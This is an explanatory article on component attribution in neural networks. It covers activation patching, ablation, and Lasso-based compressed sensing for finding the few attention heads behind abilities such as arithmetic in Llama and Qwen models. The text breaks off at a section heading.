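# Scalable Sparse Attribution: Finding the Few Internal Components That Drive a Large Neural Network's Behaviour

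## Components, ablation and the cost of testing every part

Component attribution is the attempt to identify which internal parts of a neural network cause its behaviour. When a large language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", solves a sum or refuses a request, the parts responsible are somewhere among billions of learned numbers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, not the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases do not understand those mechanisms. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover them, in the hope that people can then monitor a model for dangerous behaviour, correct it, or predict what it will do in a new situation.

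*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of attribution. Feature attribution scores the words or pixels of an input, data attribution scores the examples a model trained on, and component attribution scores the model's internal components. Their techniques overlap a good deal.

You can find out what a part of a model does by disabling it and seeing what changes. This is hard to do for every part of a large model because there are a great many parts, some matter only in combination, and each test requires running the model again.

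### A transformer as a graph of parts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions, which in words come to:

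> stream after attention = stream + sum of the attention heads' outputs
>
> stream after the layer = stream after attention + output of the MLP

(They leave out the steps that rescale the vector, as most such accounts do.)

An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position, it computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from that position and every earlier one. It turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a non-linear function to get a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that activation to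 the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) represents a transformer as a graph. Its nodes are the model's components, and an edge connects one node to another if the first node's output is a direct input to the second. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, because its activation differs between them and a researcher can intervene at either position.

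Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. A node can be a whole layer, an attention head, one of a head's query, key, value or output vectors, or a single neuron. Some work uses learned features, which are directions in activation space that a separately trained sparse model finds. "Component" here means any of these, or a piece of the weights.

### Breaking a part and measuring the change

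Ablation means removing a component's contribution while the model runs. Zero ablation does this by replacing the component's output with zeros. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies zero ablation to attention heads in six open models and measures the effect as the drop in accuracy on a benchmark.

Zero ablation is appealing because it needs only a model and a test set. But zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a head's output stays close to some constant vector, later layers may depend on that constant, and zeroing the head removes it along with the informative part of the output. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), warns that zero ablation is out of distribution by construction, because it puts the model into internal states that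 ordinary inputs do not produce. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this slightly more principled than zero ablation, but for most purposes they recommend a third technique over both.

That technique is activation patching. It replaces a component's activation with one the model really did produce, on a different prompt. With their Colosseum example it goes like this:

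1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the matter of interest, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one and let the rest of the model carry on from there.
4. Record how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Do the same for the next component.

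The two prompts are called a prompt pair, and the choice of pair determines what the experiment can detect. If the replacement activations come from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro", the experiment identifies the components that represent the prompt's language. If they come from a prompt with "in the country of" in place of "in the city of", it identifies the components that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls.

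Because activation patching isolates the difference between two prompts, it can miss components that matter to both. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Components that respond to the particular politician will show an effect. Components that establish that the answer should be a country do the same thing on both prompts, so patching them changes nothing and they score zero, however much the answer depends on them. A zero therefore means only that a component does not carry the difference between these prompts, and it may still contribute to the answer.

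Kramár and colleagues write the effect of patching a node as a formula. Call the prompt that shows the behaviour x and the matched prompt x′. M(x) stands for the logits the model produces on x, and L for whatever score the researcher computes from them. Then the effect of node n is

> I(n) = E[ L( M(x | do(n ← n(x′))) ) − L( M(x) ) ]

The expression do(n ← n(x′)) comes from the mathematics of causation and means "set n to the value it has on x′, regardless of what its inputs would have given". E is an average over prompt pairs, so the formula gives the average change in score when the node's value is replaced. If the score on the Colosseum prompt is 4 and drops to 1 when a certain head gets its Louvre value, that head's effect on that pair is −3.

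Kramár and colleagues then drop the sign of the average, since they care about the size of the effect. A node that helps on half the pairs and hurts on the other half can still average out to near zero. A node that matters a lot for only one name among many also gets a low average, which they saw in a few cases. Whether that counts as a miss depends on whether the researcher wanted to explain the task in general or each prompt.

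The choice of score L deserves as much thought as the choice of prompts. Common scores are the logit difference (the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's), the log probability of the correct answer, its plain probability, and accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference because components add to the residual stream and the logits are nearly a linear function of that stream, so a component's contribution to the logit difference is about the same whatever the other components are doing. By their account, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is even less suitable for exploring, since a component that contributes substantially but doesn't change the answer gets no credit, while another may get all the credit for a small final contribution that does.

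The logit difference can also mislead when the researcher patches into a prompt that the model gets wrong. A patch that merely damages the model lowers the logit of the wrong answer, which looks like an improvement. None of these scores suits every purpose, and effects measured in different scores can't be compared. For example, Bair and colleagues report accuracy over a set of questions, while Kramár and colleagues report the log probability of one next token.

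### Necessary and sufficient, direct and indirect

The formula above describes corrupting one component in a run that shows the behaviour. Researchers call this noising, and it tests whether the component is necessary. In denoising, they run the model on the prompt *without* the behaviour, set one component to the value it has on the prompt with the behaviour, and check whether the behaviour returns. If it does, that component was sufficient to restore it. The two experiments often pick out different components.

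Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to explain why noising and denoising can reveal different components. In the circuit, component C produces the output from components A and B. If C needs both A and B, spoiling either one breaks the behaviour, so noising reveals all three components. Restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B is still wrong, so denoising reveals only C. If C needs just one of them, spoiling A has no effect because B still works, while restoring either A or B brings the behaviour back. In real transformers, a later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like the first case, and a head with a backup behaves like the second.

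When Bair and colleagues zeroed five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, accuracy on a benchmark of mathematical word problems fell by about 41 percentage points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by about 1. This is strong evidence that the heads are necessary for solving the word problems. In preliminary experiments, they kept the task's heads and knocked out most of the others, and the model did badly. The heads are therefore not a self-contained mechanism for arithmetic, despite the 41-point drop.

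A second distinction concerns the route by which a component affects the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow three definitions from the study of causation:

- The total effect is the change in output when the researcher replaces a component's value and lets every later part recompute. Ablation and activation patching measure this.
- The direct effect is the change when the researcher replaces the value but holds all other components at their original values, so that only the component's own addition to the final stream can matter.
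- The indirect effect is the change that arrives through other components, with the component's own value held at the original.

In a transformer, only components at the final token position can directly affect the prediction of the next token. Components at earlier positions can affect it only through at least one attention head.

The direct effect is easy to compute because the final stream is a sum. With the rescaling factor held fixed, a researcher can calculate how much each component adds to a given logit from one ordinary run, without any intervention. But the direct effect is zero for every component that acts only by supplying something a later component needs. These components often make up most of the mechanism, so researchers still need efficient ways to find them.

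The total effect can also understate how much a component contributes to the intact model. McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it recalled facts, and found that later layers changed their output to compensate. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, this restored roughly 70% of what the ablation had taken from the logit. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to detect. Even so, the effect of ablation is not the only reasonable definition of importance.

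Patching can also target a single edge between two components. In path patching, one chosen later component receives the changed value while everything else receives the original. This shows whether component A influences the output only through component B, or directly, with B boosting or dampening the result. Patching whole components cannot distinguish these two cases.

### What an exhaustive search costs

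Testing every attention head is tedious but possible. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so ablating the heads one at a time takes 1,024 evaluations. A more careful search removes the worst head, tests the rest again, and repeats until it has removed five. Bair and colleagues count 5,120 evaluations for this search.

A measurement budget (the number of runs or evaluations a method may use) is hard to interpret without its unit. For the mathematical task, one evaluation meant having the model answer 100 word problems, so even the simple sweep requires 102,400 worked answers. Kramár and colleagues count forward passes, each a single run of the model from prompt to logits.

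Testing every neuron takes far more compute than testing coarser parts. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, has about 2.7 billion neuron nodes, because each of its roughly 2.6 million neurons appears at every token position. Patching each node takes its own forward pass. At an assumed ten passes a second, the sweep would take eight and a half years for one prompt pair. Averaging over 120 pairs of the same length would take more than 300 billion passes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, rates component attribution as "cheap". That rating can hold for coarse parts or for methods with a shortcut, but it can't hold for patching every neuron node separately.

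The number of edges grows faster than the number of nodes. In Llama-3.1-8B, every head can feed every head in every later layer, which makes 507,904 head-to-head connections, not counting neurons or token positions.

The 1,024 heads also form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples, and the number of possible subsets has more than 300 digits. Nobody would need to test combinations if ablating several components together had about the sum of their separate effects. This is the additivity assumption, and it fails in the toy circuit. Score the behaviour as 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't. In the version where either A or B is enough, ablating one of them leaves the score at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0. The entire joint effect is interaction, meaning the part that the separate effects do not account for. Ablating one component at a time would suggest that neither A nor B matters.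 In the version where C needs both, ablating A, B or the pair lowers the score by 1, so adding up the separate effects counts the same loss twice.

### Five things that may be sparse

Researchers can avoid testing every component exactly if they assume that only a few have large effects. They can look for those few with an approximation that takes little compute, then measure the effects of the top-ranked components exactly, a step that Kramár and colleagues call verification. Verification identifies components that the approximation wrongly ranked high, but it misses false negatives, which are components with large true effects that the approximation scored as unimportant, because low-ranked components are never checked.

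"Sparse" means "mostly zero or close to zero", and the literature applies the word to several things. Bair and colleagues assume that few heads matter for a task and that their effects roughly add, and they treat interactions as noise. ProxySPEX, which they compare with their own method, estimates interactions as well. *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing circuits automatically, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that leaves out whatever was irrelevant to the output, so a circuit describes connections as well as components.

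| What is sparse | The assumption | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Effects over components | Few components have a large effect on the behaviour | Ablating random groups, then sparse regression; gradient estimates (attribution patching) followed by verification |
| Interactions | Few combinations have a joint effect that differs much from the sum of the separate ones | Interaction recovery |
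| Edges of the graph | Few connections carry the behaviour | Circuit discovery, path patching |
| Activations of features | Few learned features are active on any one input | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders |
| Weights | Few weights are non-zero, or few pieces of the weights are in use on any one input | Weight decomposition, training sparse models |

None of these assumptions implies the next. A model could have few active features on each input and still spread a behaviour evenly over all of them, and a behaviour that depends on five heads could involve interactions between all ten pairs. Methods also differ in how they rely on sparsity. Attribution patching scores every node whether or not effects are sparse, and needs sparsity only to keep the list of nodes to verify short. Sparse regression on a small number of group ablations needs sparsity to get an answer at all.

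Whether a few components drive a behaviour is partly a matter of degree. Kramár and colleagues cite many case studies in which a sparse subgraph drove a complex behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda, writing from experience with the technique, say that many components generally contribute and no single one is decisive. Both findings can hold if a few components account for most of the effect and many others account for the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging a circuit by the trade-off between its size and the performance it recovers. By that standard, recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

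The number of components that drive a behaviour also depends on the unit. Sharkey and colleagues argue that heads and neurons are poor units for dividing up a network, because a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A behaviour that involves three learned features might well spread over hundreds of neurons. Working with features would also leave fewer nodes to patch: Kramár and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features at a token position where the MLP has 500 neurons.

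## Ablating random groups and solving for the few parts that matter

Suppose a model has seven attention heads, and you want to know which ones it needs for arithmetic. Ablating them one at a time takes seven evaluations. If most of the heads don't matter, you can use fewer evaluations by ablating several heads at once, repeating this with a few different groups, and using the results to infer which heads matter.

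### Seven heads and three ablations

We can number the heads 1 to 7 in binary, so that head 1 is 001, head 3 is 011, head 5 is 101 and head 7 is 111. Each ablation removes all the heads whose numbers have a 1 in a given place.

| Ablation | Heads removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit is 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 45 points |
| Middle digit is 1 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 30 points |
| First digit is 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 15 points |

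If only one head mattered, you could read its number from the results. If it were head 6 (110 in binary), for instance, accuracy would fall in the second and third ablations but not in the first. This is group testing, which laboratories also use when they pool blood samples to find a rare infection.

Here the three readings all differ, so one head can't explain them. Suppose instead that two heads matter and their effects add. If removing one lowers the score by *a* points and removing the other lowers it by *b*, every reading must be 0, *a*, *b* or *a* + *b*. Readings of 45, 30 and 15 then require individual drops of 30 and 15. The head responsible for the 30-point drop must be in the first and second groups but not the third, and only head 3 is. The head responsible for the 15-point drop must be in the first and third groups but not the second, and only head 5 is.

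That argument depends on finding the smallest set of heads that fits the readings. This is easy with seven heads but infeasible with 1,024, since there are about 9 trillion ways to choose just five of them. The standard substitute is to find the effects that fit the readings with the smallest sum of absolute values. A computer can do this quickly, and the answer is often the same.

In this example, the substitute can't distinguish heads 3 and 5 from heads 1, 3 and 7. With effects of 15 points each, heads 1, 3 and 7 would also produce readings of 45, 30 and 15, and their effects also sum to 45. A fourth ablation that removes heads 1 and 2 together tells the two answers apart. Accuracy doesn't change if the answer is heads 3 and 5, but falls by 15 points if it is heads 1, 3 and 7. The total is then four ablations instead of seven.

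With too few measurements, the solution with the smallest sum can also be wrong. If heads 1 and 2 each account for a 10-point drop, the first three ablations give drops of 10, 10 and 0. A 10-point effect from head 3 alone would fit those results too, with a total of 10 instead of 20. The method would then select head 3, which has no effect, and miss heads 1 and 2.

### From the puzzle to the Lasso

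Compressed sensing is the mathematical theory of such puzzles: how to recover a long list of unknowns from a short list of measurements when nearly all the unknowns are zero. Bair and colleagues apply it to attention heads. They write the problem as

> y = Φx + ε

For a model with N heads and M measurements, y is the list of M accuracy scores and x is the list of the N heads' unknown effects. Φ (phi) is a table with M rows and N columns. Each row is a mask for one measurement, with a 1 for each head removed and a 0 for each head that stays. The error ε covers everything else, including any part of a joint effect that isn't a sum of separate effects.

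To estimate x they use the Lasso, a form of regression that favours sparse answers:

> x̂ = the x that minimises (1/2M) ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ‖x‖₁

The first term is the squared gap between the measured and predicted accuracies, where β₀ is the accuracy with nothing removed. The second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A head gets a non-zero coefficient only if moving it away from zero reduces the first term faster than it increases the second. Most heads don't meet this condition, so their coefficients are exactly zero. Because y is an accuracy, a head that the task depends on gets a negative coefficient, and Bair and colleagues select the five heads with the most negative ones. They set λ to 0.01 and warn that a much larger value would make every coefficient zero, so the heads couldn't be ranked.

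The sparsity assumption makes it possible to use fewer measurements than unknowns. Without it, infinitely many lists of effects would fit the data equally well. The additivity assumption makes it possible to divide a group's score among its members, because it treats the score as roughly the sum of their effects. Bair and colleagues claim only that the influence of the few important heads is approximately linear near the model's normal performance.

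If k heads matter, the theory says that a number of measurements of the order of k log(N/k) is enough. For 5 heads out of 1,024 that comes to

> 5 × ln(1,024 / 5) = 5 × 5.32 ≈ 27

or about 38 with logarithms to base 2. In practice Bair and colleagues used 100 or more. "Of the order of" leaves out a constant multiplier, so neither 27 nor 38 is a real threshold, and the result applies to suitable masks and signals that really are sparse and linear. The formula is more useful for showing how the cost grows. Doubling the number of heads doubles the cost of testing them one at a time, but adds only a few measurements here.

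How the masks are chosen also matters. In the simplest design, which Bair and colleagues call Bernoulli sampling, each mask removes each head independently with a fixed probability. With 100 masks and a 2% chance of removal, about 13% of the heads, or some 136 of 1,024, would never be removed, and no regression can recover the effect of a head that was present in every run. They prefer stratified sampling, which balances the masks so that each head is removed in about the same number of them.

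Even then, each head is absent from only about two of the 100 masks. If those two are chosen at random for each head, roughly 100 pairs of heads will share both masks, and the data can't distinguish the two heads in each pair.

### Earlier ways of testing groups

Researchers tested groups of components before anyone added the Lasso. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues compared three such methods, all of which rely on additivity, with the gradient-based method their paper recommends. The three group methods did better than patching every node in turn, but the gradient-based method did better still.

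Two of the methods are forms of group testing. One, called Blocks, divides the nodes into fixed groups, patches each group as a whole, and then tests the members individually, starting with the group that had the largest effect. Larger groups mean there are fewer to screen, but each takes longer to search.

Hierarchical search avoids this by nesting groups inside larger ones. If just one node matters and each group splits into B smaller ones, finding that node among N nodes takes B runs at each of log_B(N) levels. The total number of runs is smallest when B is about 2.7, so Kramár and colleagues split each group into three. For 1,024 heads, this would take seven levels and about 21 runs. *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification* (2025) describes a practical search of the same kind that starts with whole layers and narrows to smaller and smaller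 groups of heads, using steering (pushing activations in a chosen direction) instead of ablation.

These searches are adaptive, meaning each result determines what to test next. This is efficient when there are few effects and they all have the same sign. But if a group contains one node that raises the score by 10 and another that lowers it by 10, their effects cancel, and the search may never test either node individually. Blocks and hierarchical search also have to start again for each prompt pair, so the compute they need grows with the number of pairs.

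The third method, subsampling, avoids the repetition by drawing a fresh random group and a fresh prompt pair for every run. It estimates the effect of a node n by a subtraction:

> estimate for n = average effect of the groups that contain n − average effect of the groups that do not

This method needs many runs but no equation solving. On the three readings from the seven-head example, head 3 scores 37.5 − 15 = 22.5. Head 1 has no effect, but it also scores 22.5 (45 − 22.5) because it happened to be in the group with the biggest fall. Head 5 scores zero. Such coincidences average out over many random groups. Regression removes them with fewer runs because it accounts for which other heads were in each group.

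Kramár and colleagues also worked out what interactions do to this estimate. Suppose that pairs of nodes interact and that each node has a probability p of being in a group. Then the estimate for n comes out on average at

> effect of n + p × (sum of n's interactions with all other nodes)

The reason is that whenever n is in the group, each of its partners is there too with probability p, and brings that fraction of the interaction with it. Take two heads that back each other up, so that losing either costs nothing and losing both costs 50 points. At p = 0.03 each gets an estimate of 1.5 points. That is slightly too high as a measure of what the head does alone, and far too low to alert anyone to the 50 points. (Kramár and colleagues also use these random subsets to bound what their gradient method may have missed.)

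Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fitted a regression. Their method, COAR, is the nearest forerunner of the Lasso approach. It works on one input at a time:

1. Zero a random fraction of the model's components, typically 2.5% to 10%.
2. Run the model and record its margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong one.
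3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random groups.
4. Fit an ordinary least-squares regression, with one coefficient per component, that predicts the margin from the list of what was missing.

Shah and colleagues judged the coefficients by how well their sums predicted the effects of ablating random groups held out from the regression. For an image classifier with 22,720 components, they report a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and measured outputs when 5% of the components were ablated. Adding up the exactly measured effects of ablating each component alone gave a correlation of 0.34. This gap makes sense if components interact, because an ordinary ablation measures what a component does in an intact model, while a regression coefficient describes its average effect in a model already missing 5% of its parts.

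The same test gives some idea of how far additivity holds in language models. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Shah and colleagues divided the weights into 64,512 components and found an average correlation of 0.85 on short children's stories. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the average was 0.66 on yes-or-no reading questions. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that a plain sum accounts for, about 72% for GPT-2 and 44% for Phi-2. The rest is partly interaction and partly error in the estimates, and we can't tell from the correlation alone how much each contributes.

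COAR doesn't save runs, however. The classifier with 22,720 components took 100,000 random ablations, over four times as many as ablating each component once. Shah and colleagues say they could use two to five times fewer with little loss, and a fivefold reduction would bring the number down to about one per component. Because the 100,000 measurements outnumber the unknowns, ordinary least squares can estimate the components' effects without assuming they are sparse.

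The runs did produce useful coefficients. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an image classifier with a backdoor, so that a small blue square in the corner made it mistake many other things for aeroplanes and reduced its accuracy from 89% to 37%. Using ten example images with and without the square, they compared COAR scores and zeroed the 25 filters (about 1% of the total) whose scores differed most in the relevant direction. Accuracy on images with the square rose to 84%, and accuracy on clean images fell by no more than one percentage point.

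### Attention heads in Llama and Qwen

Bair and colleagues, by contrast, used about a tenth as many measurements as unknowns. They studied three Llama models from Meta and three Qwen models from Alibaba, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for the heads behind four abilities: solving grade-school maths word problems (GSM8K), writing short programs (MBPP), swearing and rhyming.

The table gives the score before and after zeroing the five heads that the method selected, averaged over three random seeds. For swearing, the score is the number of swear words as a percentage of the number the intact model produced. The last column gives the largest fall in the average score across four general benchmarks from zeroing any of the four sets of heads.

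| Model | Word problems | Code | Swearing | Rhyming | Largest general fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 58.4 → 46.7 | 100 → 20.0 | 65.5 → 47.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 46.2 → 35.8 | 100 → 64.0 | 67.3 → 47.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 32.2 → 25.3 | 100 → 27.0 | 41.6 → 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 36.0 → 0.0 | 100 → 67.4 | 56.6 → 26.5 | 2.6 |
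| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 37.6 → 2.7 | 100 → 38.8 | 38.9 → 11.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 53.6 → 4.6 | 100 → 78.2 | 29.2 → 11.8 | 1.8 |

These are large effects for five heads out of hundreds. Zeroing five random heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the word-problem score by 6 points, give or take 6, and most other scores by less than 3. The swearing figures are the least reliable. They come from only 12 prompts, and in two of the Qwen models the standard deviation across seeds was about 30 points.

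The general averages also hide some damage. In Qwen 2.5 7B, zeroing the coding heads reduced the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 80 to 71, while scores on the other three benchmarks changed little or fell by a few points.

The heads that the method finds with one dataset also affect scores on others that test the same ability, which suggests that they don't just handle that dataset's quirks. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the heads for word problems lowered the score on bare arithmetic questions by 60 points, an even larger drop than on the word problems. Zeroing the heads found with the arithmetic questions lowered the word-problem score by 37 points. Similarly, zeroing the coding heads lowered the score on a second programming benchmark.

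Earlier work independently supports two of the heads. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues closely inspected how Llama 3.1 8B does arithmetic and identified three heads with specific roles. Head 21 of layer 16 tends to attend to the first number in a sum, and head 13 of layer 15 to the second. The Lasso selected both from accuracy scores alone. Zeroing just these two heads lowers accuracy by about 35 points, which is most of the drop. The third head from the earlier work, in layer 2, is not among the five that Bair and colleagues list.

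Some heads turned up for nearly every task. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and set them aside before choosing the five. They found universal heads in five of the six models, all in the first two layers. Zeroing head 29 of layer 1 in Llama 3.1 8B reduces performance on mathematics by 81 points, on code by 63 and on the general benchmarks by 38. The model then repeats one sentence over and over instead of making arithmetic mistakes, or answers every programming exercise with the same function for testing prime numbers. A regression on a single task can't distinguish a universal head from a specialised one, so the method needs the check against other tasks.

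The separation is still imperfect afterwards. In Qwen 2.5 7B, four of the five word-problem heads are in the first two layers, and one of them is also on the list for rhyming.

No method produced a large drop in Llama 3.1 8B's score on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions testing knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. Zeroing the five heads the Lasso selected lowered the score by 0.5 points on biology, 3.2 on chemistry and 2.6 on cybersecurity. The Lasso returns a top five whether or not a few heads drive the behaviour, and only the follow-up ablation showed that these five hardly mattered.

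In the two smaller Llama models, ablating one or two heads reduced accuracy on WMDP to near chance. Ablating the same heads hurt performance as much on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but very little on tasks in other formats. Bair and colleagues suggest that these heads serve knowledge-based multiple-choice questions in general. A researcher who had tested only WMDP could easily have concluded that they were specific to hazardous knowledge.

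They also conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly, but their results only partly support this. On word problems, the three Llama models lose 52%, 62% and 69% of their original score, from largest to smallest, which is the opposite of the claimed trend. Among the Qwen models, the mid-sized one loses the most.

### What a hundred measurements buy

Each measurement still requires running a whole test set, so testing 100 masks on 100 word problems took 10,000 worked answers. Bair and colleagues compared their two mask designs with a single pass over all the heads and with a repeated search for the worst head, which they call greedy. The falls for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows, with the number of evaluations in brackets.

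| Method | Word problems | Code | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 55.4 (5,120) | 20.0 (5,120) | 59.3 (5,120) |
| One pass over all heads | 47.9 (1,024) | 17.0 (1,024) | 43.4 (1,024) |
| Lasso, coin-flip masks | 39.5 (200) | 9.4 (200) | 28.3 (100) |
| Lasso, balanced masks | 48.4 (100) | 16.0 (200) | 34.5 (100) |

The paper's saving of "up to 50×" is relative to greedy search. One pass over all heads does nearly as well on word problems and code, and relative to that the saving is about tenfold for word problems and fivefold for code. The 48.4 in the table is also a fairly lucky result, since the average over three seeds was 40.6.

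The 100 evaluations also exclude those needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at removal rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, then keeping the combination that finds the heads whose removal does the most damage. Running all nine combinations from scratch takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the 1,024 of a full pass. Reusing settings from a similar model avoids this but carries some risk, because the best removal rate can vary by task even within one model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 2% for word problems, 1% for code and 5% for rhyming. On a model of this size, the method therefore saves evaluations when used repeatedly but may not for a single question. The saving should grow with the number of components, because the number of evaluations in a full pass grows in proportion to them and the number of masks, in theory, does not.

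It is less clear whether the method finds the right heads. Bair and colleagues treated the single pass over all heads as the truth and measured the fraction of its top five heads that the Lasso recovered (Recall@5). This was 0.33 with 100 evaluations, or fewer than two heads out of five, and 0.53 with 300. Even for the top two heads, recall was only 0.5 with 100 evaluations.

Their explanation is that only two heads matter much for word problems, so the choice of heads for positions three to five is close to random. This is plausible, because greedy search and the single pass, the two methods that use the most compute, agree on only three of five heads for word problems and one of five for code. A score based on 100 questions also has a sampling error of around 4 points, which is enough to change the ranking of heads with small effects, though the error is smaller when two runs use the same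 questions.

But it doesn't explain why the method found, on average, only one of the top two heads. With 100 masks, the Lasso is better at finding a group whose removal hurts performance than at listing the heads that matter. The group may be enough for model editing, but missing one of the two main heads is a serious omission in an account of how the model does arithmetic. More masks help. The drop on word problems grew from 41 points with 100 evaluations to 52 with 300.

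*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a study of models that communicate through internal representations instead of text, uses the recipe with more measurements. It uses 200 masks, each removing about 5% of 1,152 heads, so every head is removed by around ten masks. Each mask is tested on 100 questions. The paper describes the additive model as a heuristic for ranking heads and explicitly does not assume that heads act independently. This is a more modest claim than saying the model recovers the heads' true effects, and it is easier to defend.

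### How many heads to remove at once

If the removal rate is low, each head is removed in very few masks, so the estimate of its effect depends on one or two noisy measurements. With 100 masks at a 1% rate, each head gets only one measurement, which Bair and colleagues regard as the minimum. If the rate is high, the model stops working, and it is hard to tell which of the removed heads caused the failure.

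Universal heads make this worse. Removing either of two such heads in Llama 3.1 8B cuts the word-problem score from 78.5 to about 1. At a 2% ablation rate, one mask in 25 removes at least one of the two, and at 10%, about one in five does. The score under those masks is already near zero, so also removing an important arithmetic head barely lowers it further, and additivity fails. The regression also has to divide the large drop among all the heads the mask removed.

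Interactions between components are another reason to keep groups small, because they bias the subsampling estimate in proportion to the ablation rate. Kramár and colleagues settled on 1% or 3% after finding early on that larger values consistently did worse. For image models, which tolerate somewhat higher rates, Shah and colleagues used 5% or 10%. They found that removing 15% badly damaged their convolutional networks but not their vision transformer, and that coefficients predict best at about the rate used to fit them. The same head may therefore get a different coefficient at 2% than at 10%, and neither necessarily equals the effect of removing that head alone.

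Groups can be larger when the intervention is milder. When Shah and colleagues halved the activations of the chosen components instead of zeroing them, predicted and measured results for a small image classifier had a correlation above 0.75 for most group sizes between 1% and 40% of components. Coefficients from the halving experiment also predicted the results of zeroing fairly well. Nobody has yet reported whether halving would reduce the number of masks the Lasso needs in a language model.

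Group ablation also compounds the distortions of zeroing, because a mask at 2% zeroes about 20 heads of Llama 3.1 8B at once. Shah and colleagues note that ablating a component is not the same as removing it, and the regression predicts the effects of the distortion as well as those of losing the heads. Bair and colleagues replaced the outputs of their five arithmetic heads with average values instead of zeros. The word-problem score fell by 36 points rather than 41, a difference within the variation between runs, so zeroing exaggerates the effect of these heads little, if at all. But the comparison covers only the final five heads, and the search that found them used zeros.

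I'd expect the distortion to be greatest for the universal heads, if the one Bair and colleagues examined is typical. Head 31 of layer 0 in Llama 3.1 8B attends overwhelmingly to the marker that opens every text. That marker always has the same value vector in the first layer, so the head must add nearly the same thing to the stream for every prompt. Zeroing the head removes a constant that later layers depend on, while replacing its output with the average would leave that constant almost intact. Bair and colleagues report no test of universal heads with average values, so we don't know how much of these heads' importance comes from what they compute and how much from later layers depending on the constant.

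## Finding parts that matter only in combination

Two redundant heads are a simple case in which additivity fails. Suppose a model scores 40 points on a task. Removing head A or head B alone leaves the score at 40, but removing both lowers it to zero, so ablating one head at a time gives each head an attribution score of zero.

Ablating random groups gives each head an effect of 40p points, where p is the probability that a mask removes a given head. This follows from the formula Kramár and colleagues derived for subsampling, and a regression with enough masks gives the same result.

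| Heads removed per mask | Effect given to each head | Masks that remove both |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0 | None |
| 2% | 0.8 points | 1 in 2,500 |
| 10% | 4 points | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 20 points | 1 in 4 |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the experimental design. At a 2% rate, there is only about a 4% chance that any of 100 masks removes both heads.

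The removal rate also matters. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tried rates from 12.5% to 87.5% on models that take both images and text. At rates above 50%, fewer top-ranked heads were needed to reach a given level of faithfulness (how closely they reproduce what the full model does). Low rates suit researchers who, like Kramár and colleagues, want to know what each part does in an otherwise intact model. But for researchers looking for backups, the 40p points are the only sign that A and B matter.

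### Writing the score as a sum of interactions

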